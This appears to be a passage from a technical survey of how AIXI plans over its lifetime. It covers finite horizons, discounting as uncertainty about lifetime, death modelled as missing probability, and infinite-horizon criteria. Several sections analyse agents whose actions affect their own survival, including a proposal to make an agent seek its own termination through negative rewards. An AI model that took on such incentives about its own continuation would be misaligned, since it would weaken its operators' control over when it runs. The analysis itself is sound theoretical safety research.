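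AIXI meets this condition without any addition to the formula. Its action depends on the complete history, and a history of k - 1 action–percept pairs means the agent is in cycle k. Since the formula contains m, the agent plans over exactly m - k + 1 cycles. Hutter notes that when complete histories serve as states, each state occurs at most once in the agent's life, so AIXI can't confuse an early cycle with a late one that looks the same. If a program that approximates AIXI keeps only the last few observations to save memory, it can no longer tell which cycle it is in, and its designer has to supply the remaining time as an extra input.

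Researchers in dynamic programming and optimal control had long known that the best action depends on the time left. In 2017, Pardo and colleagues found that researchers in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error, had largely overlooked this, as had the designers of popular benchmarks. They compared two versions of a standard learning algorithm on 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps. Only one version received the remaining time as an input, and it did better on several tasks. The difference was greatest when all rewards counted equally, a setting in which the other version often became unstable. On a pole-balancing task, the version that received the time learned that the expected future reward declines towards the limit, while the other learned a single average for all times.

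The clock also changed behavior near the end of an episode. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the version with the clock learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

That is a good result if the task ends after 300 steps. Often it does not, and the experimenter uses a time limit only to restart the program from varied positions during training. In this case, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the program add its own estimate of the last state's future value instead of counting everything after the limit as zero. A Hopper agent trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Hutter's formula always counts everything after cycle m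 as zero, so a fixed m suits AIXI only when the task itself ends there, not just the training episode.

### A reference machine that makes every policy optimal

So far we have not needed to specify the universal Turing machine that determines the programs' weights. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that for every finite lifetime m, there is a machine under which all policies are optimal for AIXI, so planning over that lifetime gives it no reason to prefer one policy to another. They call the resulting weights the indifference prior.

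The construction scrambles the agent's actions. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be an ordinary machine. A new machine reads the first m bits of each program as a list of instructions, one for each cycle. If bit k is 0, the machine passes on the action of cycle k unchanged, and if it is 1, the machine swaps that action for the other one. It then runs the rest of the program on U with the resulting actions.

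Suppose that in a single cycle under U, action 1 is rewarded with probability 0.9 and action 0 with probability 0.2. Under the new machine, half the weight belongs to programs that swap the actions and half to programs that don't. Action 1 is now rewarded with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and so is action 0. The agent can't overcome this by learning, because each cycle has its own instruction to swap or not, and the agent can't infer the instruction for cycle 2 from the one for cycle 1.

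The proof for m cycles uses the same symmetry. There are 2^m lists of instructions, all with equal weight. Whatever m actions the agent takes, the lists turn them into every possible sequence of m actions, each exactly once, so the total weight of the programs that print a given series of percepts is the same for every sequence of actions. Nothing the agent does changes the rewards it expects up to cycle m, and later rewards don't count. For more than two actions, the machine shifts them cyclically instead of swapping them.

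The new machine is still universal because it can run any program for U with m zeros added to the front. Every computable environment therefore keeps a positive weight, and the agent still satisfies the definition of AIXI.

Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural because it has no program of m bits or fewer. They also point out that the machine depends on m, and that the result no longer holds if the lifetime increases while the machine stays fixed. The instructions cover only the first m cycles, so the agent's actions matter again from cycle m + 1 on. With a machine built for 1,000 cycles, an agent with a lifetime of 2^32 cycles is indifferent for the first 1,000 and has preferences after that. A different machine, however, makes the same agent indifferent for all 2^32 cycles.

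To exclude such machines, requiring that an ordinary machine U be easy to simulate on the new machine works better than requiring that the new machine be easy to simulate on U. Leike and Hutter's indifference machine needs m extra bits to simulate U, so it fails the first requirement when m is large. It can still meet the second, because they calculate that simulating it on U takes a number of extra bits that depends on the complexity of U and of m, but not on the size of m. That number stays small for a lifetime such as 2^(2^16), which has a short description.

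Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions can pass both tests. It takes any computable policy, such as always performing action 0, and adds to the mixture an environment that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows this policy. If the agent deviates, it gets reward 0 forever. While the agent follows the policy, nothing it sees is evidence against this environment. Suppose values range from 0 to 1, where 1 means the highest possible reward in every remaining cycle, and the added environment has 100 times the weight of ξ. Deviating is then worth at most 1/101, so the agent follows the policy whenever it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so. Simulating U on the corresponding machine takes only 7 extra bits, and the machine is easy to describe if the policy is.

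This is the irreversible trial from earlier in this section, with most of the weight on the trap, and a longer lifetime does not make the agent bolder. Leike and Hutter also conclude that, when the lifetime is finite, for any policy there is some universal mixture under which that policy's actions are the only optimal ones up to cycle m. A finite lifetime allows only finitely many histories, so there is a smallest positive value among the policy's expected values across them, and the weights can be chosen to make deviating worth less than that.

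These results contradict Hutter's claim that the horizon is the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI. For any finite m, the choice of machine alone can determine whether the agent has preferences and which actions it prefers. The thresholds in bits also depend on the machine. Hutter's later wording is easier to defend because it requires a "reasonable" machine as well as a lifetime. But it leaves open what counts as reasonable, and Leike and Hutter report that the one attempt they discuss to single out natural machines mathematically failed.

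The theorems show that bad machines exist, but not that a machine chosen for ordinary reasons is likely to be bad. Nobody would build m scrambling instructions into a machine by accident. Someone who fixes the machine first, without considering m or any favoured policy, avoids the indifference construction and can then judge a proposed lifetime by the behaviour it produces on that machine.

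## Planning when the lifetime is unknown

Operators seldom decide in advance exactly when to switch an agent off, partly because, as Hutter notes, how long they are willing to run it often depends on how good its outputs are. In that case, they may not want the agent to delay a good output for a marginal gain, as it does in the growing-bonus example. Hutter suggests giving later rewards less weight.

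How to set the weights depends on what ends the agent's life. If the agent can't influence the cause, as with a power cut, the weights follow from the chance that the agent is still running in each cycle. If the agent's own actions make the end more or less likely, a fixed list of weights can't represent this, so the environment model has to include the ending.

### A lifetime the agent can't influence

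Let T be the last cycle the agent runs, and suppose T is random and independent of the agent's actions and percepts. The agent's expected total reward is then

Σ_m P(T = m) · (r_1 + … + r_m) = Σ_k P(T ≥ k) · r_k

The two sides are equal because r_k appears in the bracket for every m from k onwards, and the probabilities of those lifetimes add up to P(T ≥ k). For example, if T is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, the sum is r_1 + (2/3)·r_2 + (1/3)·r_3. If the rewards are uncertain too, the expected value of each reward replaces r_k.

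Uncertainty about T therefore acts as a discount sequence with γ_k = P(T ≥ k). Conversely, any sequence that starts at 1, never rises and tends to 0 gives the survival probabilities of an agent whose lifetime is k with probability γ_k - γ_{k+1}. *Death and Discounting* (Shwartz, 2001) describes discounted Markov decision processes, which are planning problems where the next state depends only on the current state and action, as equivalent to problems with a finite, random duration.

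Surviving doesn't give the agent a reason to change its plan. The agent weights each cycle's reward by the chance that its lifetime T extends that far. If it is still running in cycle k, the weight of a later cycle j rises from P(T ≥ j) to P(T ≥ j)/P(T ≥ k). The divisor is the same for every j, so all later weights grow by the same factor and the best plan stays the best. Suppose T is uniform on 1 to 100. In cycle 1, the weights of cycles 60 and 80 are 0.41 and 0.21. If the agent reaches cycle 51, both weights double, to 0.82 and 0.42.

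If T has the same uniform distribution, the agent in the growing-bonus example has to weigh a larger bonus against the risk that its lifetime ends before it claims one.

| Claim in cycle | Bonus | Chance of still running | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| 9 | 0.889 | 0.92 | 0.818 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.91 | 0.819 |
| 11 | 0.909 | 0.90 | 0.818 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 0.51 | 0.500 |
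| 100 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

The best cycle to claim is cycle 10, but an agent that knew T was 100 would wait until cycle 100. The table also shows why the average lifetime is a poor substitute for the whole distribution. The average is 50.5 cycles, but an agent that planned for m = 50 would have an expected reward of only 0.50. An agent that learned T at the start of its life would earn (T-1)/T, which averages 0.948. In this environment, knowing the lifetime therefore raises the expected reward by about 0.13 over claiming at cycle 10.

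In the work-and-holiday example, the same kind of uncertainty makes little difference. Suppose the lifetime T is uniform on 1 to 110. The best plan for a known lifetime of 110 is to work ten cycles and rest for a hundred, and its expected total is now 45.9. Working nine cycles, resting for 81, working four more and resting for 16 does slightly better, with 46.2. The difference is small because an agent that ends early loses only part of its holiday, whereas in the growing-bonus example it loses the whole bonus.

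### Constant and unknown survival chances

Suppose the agent survives from each cycle to the next with the same probability γ. It is certain to run in cycle 1, so P(T ≥ k) = γ^(k-1), which gives geometric discounting. Its average lifetime is 1/(1-γ) cycles, or 100 cycles when γ = 0.99. At that value of γ, claiming the growing bonus is worth 0.822 in either cycle 10 or cycle 11.

Waiting from cycle k to cycle k+1 raises the expected bonus only while k² is less than 1/(1-γ), the agent's average lifetime in cycles. The agent therefore waits for about the square root of that lifetime. If the average is 10,000 cycles, it claims the bonus at around cycle 100, while an agent certain of living 10,000 cycles would wait until the last one.

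Hutter accepts geometric weights when the survival chance is constant, but objects that they don't solve the horizon problem because they introduce a new arbitrary time scale, 1/(1-γ). Choosing γ = 0.999 instead of 0.99 raises the average lifetime from 100 cycles to 1,000. The objection is strong if γ is meant to suit every environment, but much weaker if an operator can estimate γ from records of how long similar agents ran.

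If γ is unknown, the agent can average over the possible values. Suppose half of all operators stop their agents with probability 0.1 after each cycle, and the other half with probability 0.01. The weight of cycle k is then

γ_k = (1/2) · 0.9^(k-1) + (1/2) · 0.99^(k-1)

An agent still running in cycle 51 can be about 99% sure that it has one of the more patient operators. Its only evidence is that it has survived, and its plans remain consistent because the weights in the formula already account for that evidence. Shwartz argues that a mixture of discount factors generally describes a process with partial information, not one with several time scales. Here, the agent does not know which kind of operator it has.

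Researchers who study how people and animals value delayed rewards have used the same idea. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* reports a result by Sozou about rewards that may be lost while someone waits for them. If the chance of loss per unit of time is a known constant λ, the value of the reward falls exponentially with the delay t, as e^(-λt). If λ is uncertain, the right weight is an average of such exponentials, which for a suitable distribution is exactly hyperbolic:

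∫ f(λ) · e^(-λt) dλ = 1/(1 + κt)

This holds when λ has an exponential distribution with mean κ. With κ = 0.05, the weight is 1/2 at a delay of 20 and 1/4 at a delay of 60. If λ were known to be 0.05, the weights at those delays would be about 0.37 and 0.05. Uncertainty about the risk leaves more weight on the distant future because anyone still waiting after a long time probably faces a low risk. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that Sozou's hypothesis equates the value of a delayed reward with its statistical expectation, which leaves no role for an aversion to waiting.

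When time is counted in cycles and every γ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, averaging γ^(k-1) gives a chance of exactly 1/k of surviving to cycle k. An agent that has reached cycle k then has a k/(k+1) chance of reaching the next cycle and an even chance of reaching cycle 2k.

With these weights, the agent is certain to stop eventually, but its average lifetime is infinite, because the average lifetime is the sum of the survival probabilities and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. This causes no problem in the growing-bonus example, since there is only one bonus to collect. The agent claims it in cycle 2, and the expected reward is 0.25 because the agent has only a 1/2 chance of getting that far.

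In environments that keep giving rewards, expected total rewards can become infinite. The agent then can't compare its options, just as with an endless lifetime.

### A universal prior over lifetimes

AIXI gives every computable environment a weight that depends on its shortest description. It would be natural to treat the lifetime in the same way and set

P(T = m) proportional to 2^(-K(m))

where K(m) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints m. Nobody would then have to pick a lifetime or a survival chance. But this prior also makes the average lifetime infinite.

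To see why, consider a simple way to describe m. Its binary digits take about log m bits (with logarithms to base 2), and about 2 log log m more bits are enough to mark where the digits end. For m = 2^32 this comes to roughly 32 + 10 = 42 bits, plus a constant that doesn't depend on m. The shortest program can't be longer than this, so K(m) is at most about log m + 2 log log m, and for some positive constant c

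P(T = m) ≥ c / (m · log² m)

Hutter gives the same bound for 2^(-K(k)), which he considers as a weight for the reward of cycle k. Multiplying the bound by m and adding over all lifetimes gives an average lifetime of at least c · Σ 1/log² m. This sum is infinite because its terms shrink too slowly. Up to m = 2^20, each term is at least 1/400, so the sum exceeds 2,600, and up to m = 2^30 it exceeds a million.

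The survival chances P(T ≥ k) fall no faster than in proportion to 1/log k, so they can't serve as discount weights with a finite sum. This lower bound shrinks by a factor of only 2,048 between cycle 2^32 and cycle 2^65536, the numbers Hutter uses for a realistic lifetime and a very large one. The agent again faces plans with infinite expected total reward, so the horizon problem returns.

Dividing the prior by m, so that P(T = m) is proportional to 2^(-K(m))/m, would make the average lifetime finite without introducing a time scale. But this favours short lifetimes over long ones with equally short descriptions, which a preference for short descriptions does not justify. The only reason to divide by m is to make the average finite.

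Hutter proposes using 2^(-K(k)) directly as the weight of cycle k, which also gives a finite sum. These weights can't be the survival probabilities of any random lifetime, because the chance of surviving to cycle k never rises as k grows, whereas 2^(-K(k)) rises sharply at numbers with short descriptions, such as a million.

AIXI also has beliefs about its lifetime that its designer didn't specify, because the mixture ξ includes programs that imitate some environment up to cycle m and then stop. Such a program is at most about K(m) bits longer than the program for the environment it imitates, so ξ already contains something close to the universal prior over lifetimes. The stopping time can also depend on the agent's actions.

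### When actions affect survival

Hutter called the lifetime T unknown because operators run good agents for longer. If so, T depends on the agent's actions, and the fixed weights he proposes don't account for that. The mismatch is clearest in his 2000 paper, which supports exponential weights by assuming that survival in each cycle is proportional to past reward. An agent could then improve its chance of survival by raising its reward, which a fixed exponential can't express. The later text instead assumes a constant survival chance γ, which leads to exponential weights but leaves out the operator's judgement.

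For example, suppose an agent can either rush its work in each cycle, for a reward of 1, or take care, for a reward of 0.8. The operator keeps it running with probability 0.5 after a rushed cycle and 0.9 after a careful one. On average, an agent that always rushes lasts two cycles and earns a total reward of 2, while one that always takes care lasts ten cycles and earns 8.

An agent that plans with fixed weights will always rush, because rushing yields more reward in every cycle and the weights don't depend on what the agent does. Better estimates of the weights don't help, since the agent rushes whether its designer bases them on the survival of rushed agents or of careful ones. The agent can choose to work carefully only if it predicts how the operator will respond, as it would predict any other consequence of its actions.

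### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that AIXI's definition already contains a way to make such predictions. They interpret the probability missing from a semimeasure such as ξ as the probability that the agent dies. For an environment ν, a history and an action a_k, this probability is

L_ν = 1 - Σ_{e_k} ν(e_k | history, a_k)

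In the first section's numerical example, ξ's predicted probabilities added up to 0.9, so the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to dying in that cycle. "Dying" here means only that no further percept arrives. The agent is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action, so it can't act again without another percept.

The missing probability can depend on the history and on the action, so it can represent any pattern of risks. For the agent that can rush or take care, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to 0.5 after a rushed cycle and 0.9 after a careful one. With these probabilities, AIμ takes care.

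A more familiar way to model death is to add a state that the agent can never leave. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models agree if the reward in that state is 0. Starting from any semimeasure, they add a death percept with reward 0, give it the missing probability so that the probabilities add up to 1, and make it repeat forever once it appears. Every policy keeps the same value because the only new terms in the sum are rewards of 0. An agent that uses semimeasures therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, even though its definition doesn't include this number.

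Whether 0 is a good or bad outcome depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues show that if rewards are bounded and nonnegative, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes such an action whenever one is available. Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [-1, 0] therefore makes the agent seek death rather than avoid it.

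Subtracting 1 from each reward also affects the choice between rushing and taking care, since a rushed cycle then earns 0 and a careful one -0.2. Always rushing now has an expected total of 0 and always taking care has -2, so the agent rushes and tends to stop sooner. If the agent couldn't influence T, the subtraction would lower every plan's expected total by the average lifetime and leave the ranking unchanged, as long as that average is finite. Here the agent can influence T, so the subtraction lowers the expected total more for plans with longer average lifetimes. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number still leaves the ranking unchanged.

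AIμ may still risk death when rewards are nonnegative, because the theorem covers only certain death. Suppose ten cycles remain. A safe action gives a reward of 0.1 in each cycle, for a total of 1. A risky action kills the agent at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives 1 in each cycle, for an expected total of 5, so the agent chooses the risky action.

Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would end itself once it became capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that a safe way for it to end itself would be difficult to design. Once an agent can affect how long it runs, whoever sets its horizon also has to choose the zero point of its reward scale.

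### What AIXI learns about its own death

AIμ knows the true chance of death, but AIXI has to estimate it from experience. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment μ with a safe twin, which has the same percepts in the same proportions but with their probabilities scaled up to add to 1, so the agent can't die in it. Each time the agent survives a risk, the weight of μ falls relative to that of the twin. Only the agent's death would count in favour of μ, and the agent can never experience its own death.

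Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses and gives them equal weight at the start. The first, which is true, is that the agent has a constant 0.1 chance of dying in each cycle. The second is that it has no chance of dying.

| Risks survived | Weight of risky environment relative to safe one | Estimated chance of death next cycle | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.026 | 0.1 |
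| 50 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |

For AIXI itself, Martin and colleagues prove that the estimated chance of death tends to zero along the history the agent lives through, whatever the true chance is. This is because the squared differences between ξ's predictions and those of the safe twin have a finite expected sum, so the differences tend to zero. An agent with a constant 0.1 chance of death at each risk has only about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 risks and almost no chance of getting close to the limit, but its confidence starts to grow with the first risk it survives.

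This reasoning is valid because survival is more likely in a safe environment, but it can still lower the agent's reward. In the growing-bonus example with a 0.1 chance of death after each cycle, AIμ claims the bonus in cycle 4, for an expected reward of 0.547. The agent with two hypotheses waits until cycle 6, for an expected reward of 0.492 under the true risk.

AIXI doesn't have to conclude that it is immortal, even when it becomes almost certain that it will survive if it continues as before. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with one action that is always safe and another, like jumping off a cliff, that always kills. They argue that AIXI never jumps. As long as it takes the safe action, this environment and an otherwise identical one where jumping is harmless predict exactly the same percepts. Their relative weights therefore don't change, and AIXI can still believe that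 jumping would kill it.

### Which histories count towards the value

Missing probability also creates an ambiguity in the definition of value. For an environment whose probabilities always add up to 1, the two standard ways of writing the expected total reward agree. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, show that they can disagree if the environment may end. Leaving out a constant factor and the agent's choice of actions, the two forms are

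iterative value = lim_{m→∞} Σ (γ_k r_k + … + γ_m r_m) · ν(e_k … e_m), summed over all percepts e_k to e_m

recursive value = Σ γ_k r_k · ν(e_k) + Σ γ_{k+1} r_{k+1} · ν(e_k e_{k+1}) + …, each term summed over the percepts it contains

The iterative form multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the probability of reaching cycle m. If a history ends before m, the rewards the agent received before the end don't count. As m grows, only histories that continue forever still count. The recursive form multiplies each reward by the probability of living long enough to receive it, so the reward still counts if the agent dies later. Its name comes from an equivalent rule that computes the value of each history from the next reward and the value of what follows.

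In Leike and Hutter's counterexample, the agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further reward. With γ_1 = 1, the iterative value of the first action is 0, so an agent that maximizes iterative value chooses the second action and gets 0.01 instead of 1. The recursive values of the two actions are 1 and 0.01, so an agent that maximizes recursive value chooses the first.

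A constant risk of death affects the iterative value even more strongly. When the agent chooses between rushing and taking care, its chance of reaching cycle m tends to zero as m grows, whatever its policy. If the discount weights have a finite sum, every policy then has an iterative value of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer care. The recursive value doesn't have this defect.

AIXI's finite-lifetime formula, given in the first section, also has the iterative form. It multiplies r_k + … + r_m by the probability of all the percepts up to cycle m. If a program gives a reward of 1 in each of the first 11 cycles and then stops, the formula counts all 11 rewards when m = 11 but none of them when m = 12. A longer lifetime therefore makes the agent count more rewards and also ignore more of the programs that end early.

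Leike and Hutter explain that the iterative form came first, adapted from minimax search in games, where play doesn't end unexpectedly. They decline to debate whether it is reasonable to assume that the environment may end. They prefer the recursive form because of computability. With an infinite horizon and discounting, it allows a nearly optimal version of AIXI that a program can approach through successive guesses that eventually settle. For some universal machines, no such version exists under the iterative form.

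A designer who knows the environment can avoid the discrepancy by adding Martin and colleagues' death percept. The probabilities then add up to 1, the two values agree, and the designer can choose the reward for death instead of accepting 0. This is harder for AIXI, because no general procedure can decide whether a program will print another percept or run forever without printing one.

Even with the recursive form and a model of death, AIXI needs a last cycle or discount weights. After any history and any next action, ξ gives positive weight to programs that give a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on. Without a last cycle or discounting, each of these programs adds an infinite amount to the expected total reward, so every action has infinite value. Martin and colleagues keep discount weights in their definition of value, as do Leike and Hutter.

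## Doing without a lifetime: infinite limits, averages and bounded total reward

Without a lifetime m or discount weights, AIXI can't rank its actions by total reward, because the total can be infinite. Researchers have tried to remove m by looking for an action that stays best as m grows, comparing average rewards instead of totals, or excluding environments that make the total infinite.

### Letting m grow

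For every finite m, the formula gives a best first action. If this action stayed the same for all m above some number, the agent could take it and nobody would have to choose m. Hutter thought this naive limit might be well defined, which would make the other proposals unnecessary.

The best first action may keep changing as the horizon grows. In an invented example, the agent makes an irrevocable choice in cycle 1 between two reward streams. Stream A gives 0, 2, 0, 2, … and stream B gives 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ….

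| Lifetime m | Total from A | Total from B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 999 | 998 | 999 | B |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | A |

B is better for every odd m and A for every even m, so the limit doesn't exist.

Hutter proposes a repair that always gives an answer. Let Y_k(m) be the set of actions that the formula selects in cycle k for at least one lifetime of m or more cycles. In cycle k, the agent may take any action that is in Y_k(m) for every m, meaning one that is best for arbitrarily large lifetimes. In the example, both A and B qualify, and Hutter's alphabetical rule would pick A. If the naive limit exists, it is the only action that qualifies.

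Such an action always exists when the agent has finitely many actions. Each of the infinitely many possible lifetimes has a best action, so at least one action must be best for infinitely many lifetimes. With infinitely many actions, such an action may not exist. Suppose the agent in the growing-bonus example had to announce in cycle 1 when it would claim. The best announcement for lifetime m is "cycle m", so each announcement is best for only one lifetime.

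Hutter's repair requires only that the best action recur as the horizon grows, so it works even when the total reward does not converge. He called the resulting model mathematically elegant and parameter-free, but then showed that it can behave very badly.

### Why immortal agents are lazy

In the growing-bonus example, where a first claim in cycle k earns (k-1)/k, the naive limit exists, so the repair isn't needed. For every m greater than k, an agent that hasn't claimed before cycle k does best to wait, because a later claim earns more. In the limit, the agent therefore waits in every cycle and earns 0. It would have earned 0.99 by claiming in cycle 100.

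The work-and-holiday example ends the same way. For a finite m the agent works for about √m cycles and then rests, but the first holiday comes later and later as m grows. In the limit the agent works forever and earns nothing, which Hutter calls "obviously the worst possible behavior". He discusses the example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", although this agent never rests. The phrase fits the growing bonus better, and Hutter used it again for that example in 2006.

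As m grows, the best total in the growing-bonus example approaches 1, but the plans that achieve it approach waiting forever, which earns 0. A plan that waits for 999,999 cycles and then claims earns 0.999999, even though it is identical to waiting forever up to the claim. The continuity condition mentioned in the first section rules out such jumps in total reward.

No other policy is optimal either, since claiming in cycle k+1 always beats claiming in cycle k. A designer could accept any policy that comes within 0.01 of the unattainable 1, and the agent could then claim in cycle 100. For a tolerance of 0.001, it would have to wait until cycle 1,000. The tolerance then replaces m as a parameter that someone has to choose.

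These agents know their environment, so more learning wouldn't help them. In 2000, Hutter wrote that AIXI fails in the work-and-holiday environment just as AIμ does. The later text claims only that it "(probably)" fails. Hutter took some comfort that the weakness isn't specific to AIXI, but this also means the problem lies in the objective, so a better mixture ξ can't fix it.

### Averaging the reward

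Another way to avoid infinite totals is to judge each policy by the limit of its average reward per cycle, (r_1 + … + r_m)/m, as m goes to infinity. The agent takes this limit for each policy and then compares the limits, whereas Hutter's repair finds the best action for each m before letting m grow.

In the work-and-holiday example, this order gives a much better result. Suppose the agent works one cycle and rests for one, works two and rests for four, works three and rests for nine, and so on. After ten rounds it has had 55 cycles of work and 385 of paid holiday, an average reward of 0.875. After 100 rounds the average is 0.985, and it tends to 1. Working forever gives an average of 0, so an agent that maximises the average won't do it.

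But the rewards from any finite number of cycles don't affect the limiting average. An agent that earns nothing for a million cycles and then 1 in every cycle has a limiting average of 1, the same as an agent that earns 1 from the start. Hutter points out that an agent can follow an arbitrary policy for the first k cycles and an optimal one afterwards without changing the average. This assumes that the first k cycles do no permanent damage. The criterion therefore doesn't determine what the agent should do now. The agent can put off the good policy by one more cycle without lowering its average, and if it does so in every cycle, it never starts. In the growing-bonus example, claiming the bonus and never claiming it both give an average of 0, because a single bonus is spread over an endless life.

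In some environments the average reward has no limit. One of Hutter's reward sequences is one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. The average is exactly 1/3 at the end of each run of 0s and approaches 2/3 at the ends of the runs of 1s. If the agent has to choose between this sequence and a steady reward of 0.5 per cycle, the option with the higher total keeps changing as the number of cycles grows. After 63 cycles the sequence totals 21 and the steady reward 31.5, but after 127 cycles the sequence totals 85 and the steady reward 63.5.

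One could compare the lowest values to which the averages keep returning, which favours the steady reward, or the highest, which favours the sequence. But this only replaces one arbitrary choice with another. Hutter's repair doesn't help either, because each option is best for some arbitrarily large values of m. Whichever the agent takes, it loses about m/6 for some arbitrarily long lifetimes m.

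Several finer criteria capture differences that the average misses. The differential gain is the limit of the total reward minus m times the average. It is 0 for the agent that earns 1 from the start and -1,000,000 for the one that begins a million cycles late, so it ranks them correctly. Hutter accepts infinite differential gains because they can still be ordered, but he objects that the limit may not exist. For example, stream A's total minus stream B's alternates forever between 0 and -1. In the work-and-holiday example, the limit exists if the average is 1, but it is always -∞ because every holiday runs out and the agent has to work again, so the criterion can't rank those policies. Another criterion compares running totals and prefers a policy whose total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Neither A nor B does this, and in the growing-bonus example each claiming date is overtaken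 by the next, so there is no best one. Under a third criterion, Blackwell optimality, a policy must be best for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. This criterion favors B, whose discounted total exceeds A's by (1-γ)/(1+γ). Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, notes that a Blackwell optimal policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The growing-bonus example has infinitely many states and no Blackwell optimal policy, because the best time to claim keeps moving later as γ approaches 1.

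### Environments that pay at most 1 in total

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, leave the sum of rewards as it is and restrict the environments. They wanted to measure an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on those that have shorter descriptions, as in ξ. A discount factor would have given them a different measure for each value of γ, and they wanted a single one. They therefore admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1:

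V = E(r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + …) ≤ 1

Since the rewards are nonnegative and their total is bounded, the sum always converges. Every policy therefore has a finite value in every admitted environment, without a lifetime, discount factor or limit of averages. The bound also excludes the programs that give a reward of 1 in every cycle from now on, whose rewards made every action's value infinite.

Legg and Hutter observe that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite and determines how much a reward counts at different times. If the total reward is bounded, the sum is finite without discounting, and the rewards, they write, have "the temporal preference already factored in". In one of their examples, the agent earns 2^(-k) in cycle k if its action differs from its previous one, and 0 otherwise. The designer of this environment has decided that each cycle counts half as much as the one before, but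 another designer could reward the same behaviour on a different schedule.

| Payment in cycle k | Most the agent can still earn after cycle 10 | After cycle 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(-k) | 0.001 | about 10^(-30) |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| 1/1,000 up to cycle 1,000, then 0 | 0.990 | 0.900 |

The three schedules reward the same skill, and each adds up to 1. An agent that needs ten cycles to discover the rule can still earn almost everything under the last schedule and almost nothing under the first. How much slow learning lowers the agent's score in the overall measure depends on each schedule's weight, which depends on the length of its program on the chosen universal machine. The measure therefore still has a time preference, but it is spread over the environments and their weights, and nobody sets it directly.

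The condition also changes the tasks a designer can give an agent. An environment that forever gives a reward of 1 for each chess game won isn't allowed, so the designer has to make later wins worth less or stop rewarding them at some point. One simple method is to cut off the rewards once the total reaches 1, but this works like a lifetime measured in reward. A task that gives 0.01 per cycle ends after 100 rewarded cycles, and one that gives 0.5 ends after two.

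The bound doesn't stop the agent from delaying, either. The growing-bonus environment pays less than 1 in total, so it satisfies Legg and Hutter's condition. Every policy has a finite value, but none is best, because claiming the bonus one cycle later always pays more. If the bonus were exactly 1 whenever the agent claimed it, the agent would be indifferent between claiming in cycle 1 and in cycle 1,000,000. Legg and Hutter write the highest possible intelligence as a maximum that AIXI attains. A bound on total reward doesn't guarantee that such a maximum exists, so their statement needs a separate argument.

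Nonnegative rewards are essential too. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) follows Legg and Hutter in leaving any discounting to the environments, but allows values between -1 and 1. In its example, an environment gives reward (-1)^t in cycle t whatever the agent does. The running total alternates between -1 and 0, so no agent has a value there. The definition of an admissible environment therefore has to require separately that the value exists for every agent.

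### When an endless lifetime does no harm

Hutter calls an environment farsighted if the naive limit exists, that is, if the agent's best action stops changing once m is large enough. The environment with streams A and B isn't farsighted. Hutter's 2000 paper says that the work-and-holiday environment isn't either, but the later text describes it as a farsighted environment in which the limit makes no sense. The later text is right because, however long the agent has already worked, working for another cycle is best for all sufficiently large m. The limit therefore exists, but the action it selects is a bad one, since the agent never rests.

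This affects Hutter's main conjecture about the limit, that letting m go to infinity makes AIXI behave correctly if the environment is "weakly separable". In 2000 he added that even the naive limit would exist. He has not proved either claim. "Weakly separable" is his loose term for the broader conditions in a list that runs from very general ones to very restrictive ones, such as independent episodes. Farsightedness is one of the broader conditions. If the conjecture required only farsightedness, the work-and-holiday environment would be a counterexample, assuming AIXI behaves there as Hutter expects. The conjecture therefore needs a stronger condition, presumably one that limits how long the agent can profitably delay its reward.

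The limit is safe for AIμ at the restrictive end of the list, where episodes are independent and bounded in length, because any sufficiently long horizon leads to the same actions. In 2000, Hutter sketched how this might carry over to AIXI. As ξ approaches μ, the episodes should also become independent under ξ, so an infinite horizon might spoil the agent's behaviour for only finitely many cycles.

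Mathematicians have proved more for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. Their results are called planning-horizon or turnpike theorems. The name "turnpike" comes from the fact that the best route for a long trip mostly follows the same fast road, wherever the trip ends. Piunovskiy restates the classical version with discounting, which goes back to Shapiro in 1968. For every discount factor γ < 1, there is a number K such that an agent with more than K cycles left always takes an action that is also optimal for the endless problem.

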